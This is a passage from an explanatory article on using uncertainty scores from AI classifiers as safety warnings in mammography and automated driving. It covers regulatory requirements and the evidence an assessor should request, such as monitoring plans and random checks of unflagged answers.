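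One of the scores was the entropy of the averaged probability for the most suspicious region, which measures total uncertainty. With this score, Healthcare in Europe reports, the combined system detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to standard reading by two radiologists. AI and radiologists can therefore divide the work usefully without splitting the uncertainty into its parts. But the radiologists' readings came from past examinations, so nobody had told them that an AI was unsure. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is a reason to test how telling radiologists this affects their readings. In a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, one of the researchers said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without any radiologist seeing their mammogram.

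### When nobody has time to review

A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second. If its perception network processes ten images a second, it moves 2.8 metres between one image and the next, and no person can review a flag in that time. The system has to choose a response itself, and several are possible:

- It can compare the camera's answer with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
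- It can treat an uncertain region as occupied and plan a path around it.
- It can slow down and leave a larger gap. Slowing from 100 to 70 km/h roughly halves the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.
- It can ask the driver to take over, if there is a driver and enough time.
- It can bring the car to a controlled stop.

Splitting the uncertainty could help to choose among these responses. Glare from a low sun mainly removes information from the camera image, so radar may supply what is missing, and the next few images may be clear. An unfamiliar object, such as a fallen wardrobe, stays unfamiliar as the car approaches, so it makes more sense to treat it as an obstacle and keep the recording for training than to wait for a better view. If the car brakes in both cases, it does not need the split for its immediate response, but the split may still help engineers decide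 which recordings to label.

False alarms limit how strongly the car can react, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. A network that processes ten images a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring a flag on three images in a row would remove almost all of them if the errors were independent, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so the same shadow may trigger all three. The rule also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

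Estimating uncertainty also takes time. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, ten passes in sequence take 200 milliseconds, during which the car travels the same 5.6 metres. An ensemble avoids this delay if the car can run the networks in parallel. Otherwise, a single-pass score may be safer, even if it ranks errors slightly less well.

A car also needs protection against objects the detector misses, which have no box to flag. To catch these misses, the system has to assess regions of the image or compare the camera's output with another sensor's.

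Kendall and Gal's road-scene experiments and the object-detection tests by Müller and colleagues used recorded images, and no vehicle acted on the uncertainty. Recorded images cannot show whether a fallback works, because braking or steering changes what the camera records next. A simulation can test the fallback if the simulated car responds to each flag. A useful test would compare the number of collisions and unnecessary stops on the same routes with the epistemic score, with softmax confidence and with no warning.

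### What regulators ask for

LaRocco and colleagues examined the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. They read it as relying on average accuracy, results for subgroups of patients and summaries of the model, and as leaving a person to interpret the output and make the final decision. They argue that current guidelines do not require a calibrated confidence for each prediction or separate reporting of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They want regulators to require both for systems that prescribe drugs on their own.

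The clinicians in their survey supported part of this proposal. About 67% would not permit an AI to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism that stops and hands over low-confidence cases. On average, the clinicians rated a system with an uncalibrated mechanism as less safe than one with no such mechanism. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the threshold, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with members from several groups.

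The EU's AI Act and the risk-management framework from the US standards institute NIST are broader still. Bakumenko and colleagues describe both as based on principles that apply to all sectors, so they leave the engineering to the developer. For high-risk systems, the Act requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, human oversight and a plan for monitoring after release. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, and override it. An uncertainty warning can help to meet these duties once they apply, but the Act does not prescribe one or mention splitting uncertainty into types.

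Vehicle rules focus on how the vehicle behaves. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to recognise when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk, normally at least ten seconds after the request. At 100 km/h the car travels 278 metres in ten seconds, so it must respond at once to an unrecognised object 80 metres ahead instead of relying on the driver to take over.

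The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, such as a detector that fails on an unusual truck. Developers who follow it reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. They could use epistemic uncertainty in that search to pick out recordings worth examining. The standard does not require separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so a manufacturer can use another kind of monitor if it produces safe behaviour.

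### What an assessor should request

A developer who presents an uncertainty warning as a safety measure should be able to give the following evidence to an assessor, who could be a regulator, a hospital's procurement team or an engineer who did not build the system.

1. **The purpose of the flag.** A written statement of which failures it should catch, who or what receives it and what happens next.
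2. **A comparison with simple scores.** Errors caught and missed by the proposed score, softmax confidence and total uncertainty, with each set to flag the same share of familiar inputs.
3. **Tests of the split.** These are necessary only if the two kinds of uncertainty lead to different actions. They should show how each number responds to more training data and to label noise, and how often cases go to the wrong remedy.
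4. **Results under realistic shifts.** The threshold has to stay fixed, and new classes need separate figures.
5. **Reasons for the threshold.** The expected costs of reviews and errors, the number of calibration examples and the expected number of false alarms per day or per hour of driving.
6. **A test of the whole decision.** For a hospital, this means clinicians using the actual display, with missed and unneeded treatments counted separately and some clinicians starting without AI and others with it. For a vehicle, it means simulations and controlled road tests that measure the time from the flag to a safe state.
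7. **A monitoring plan.** It should name the person who can change the threshold or switch the system off, and the results that would make them do so.

For the monitoring plan, Bakumenko and colleagues recommend recording inputs, predictions and true outcomes, tracking accuracy and calibration, and checking whether new data have begun to differ from the training data. The record of a warning should also include both uncertainty numbers, the threshold, the software version and what the recipient did. If reviewers agree with nearly every flagged answer, the developer should find out whether the flags are false alarms or the reviewers are deferring to the classifier.

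If staff reviewed only flagged cases, they would miss errors the classifier made with confidence. An assessor should therefore ask for regular random checks of unflagged answers. If a hospital checks 300 of 8,000 unflagged answers in a month and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That still allows for almost 80 wrong answers, so a system whose errors are very harmful needs a larger sample.

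The developer should also use the random sample to recalibrate the threshold. Flagged cases are valuable for training because they include many unfamiliar inputs, but a threshold calibrated only on them would reflect a much harder set of inputs than the classifier normally receives. The developer has to repeat the calibration and the shift tests after every retraining.
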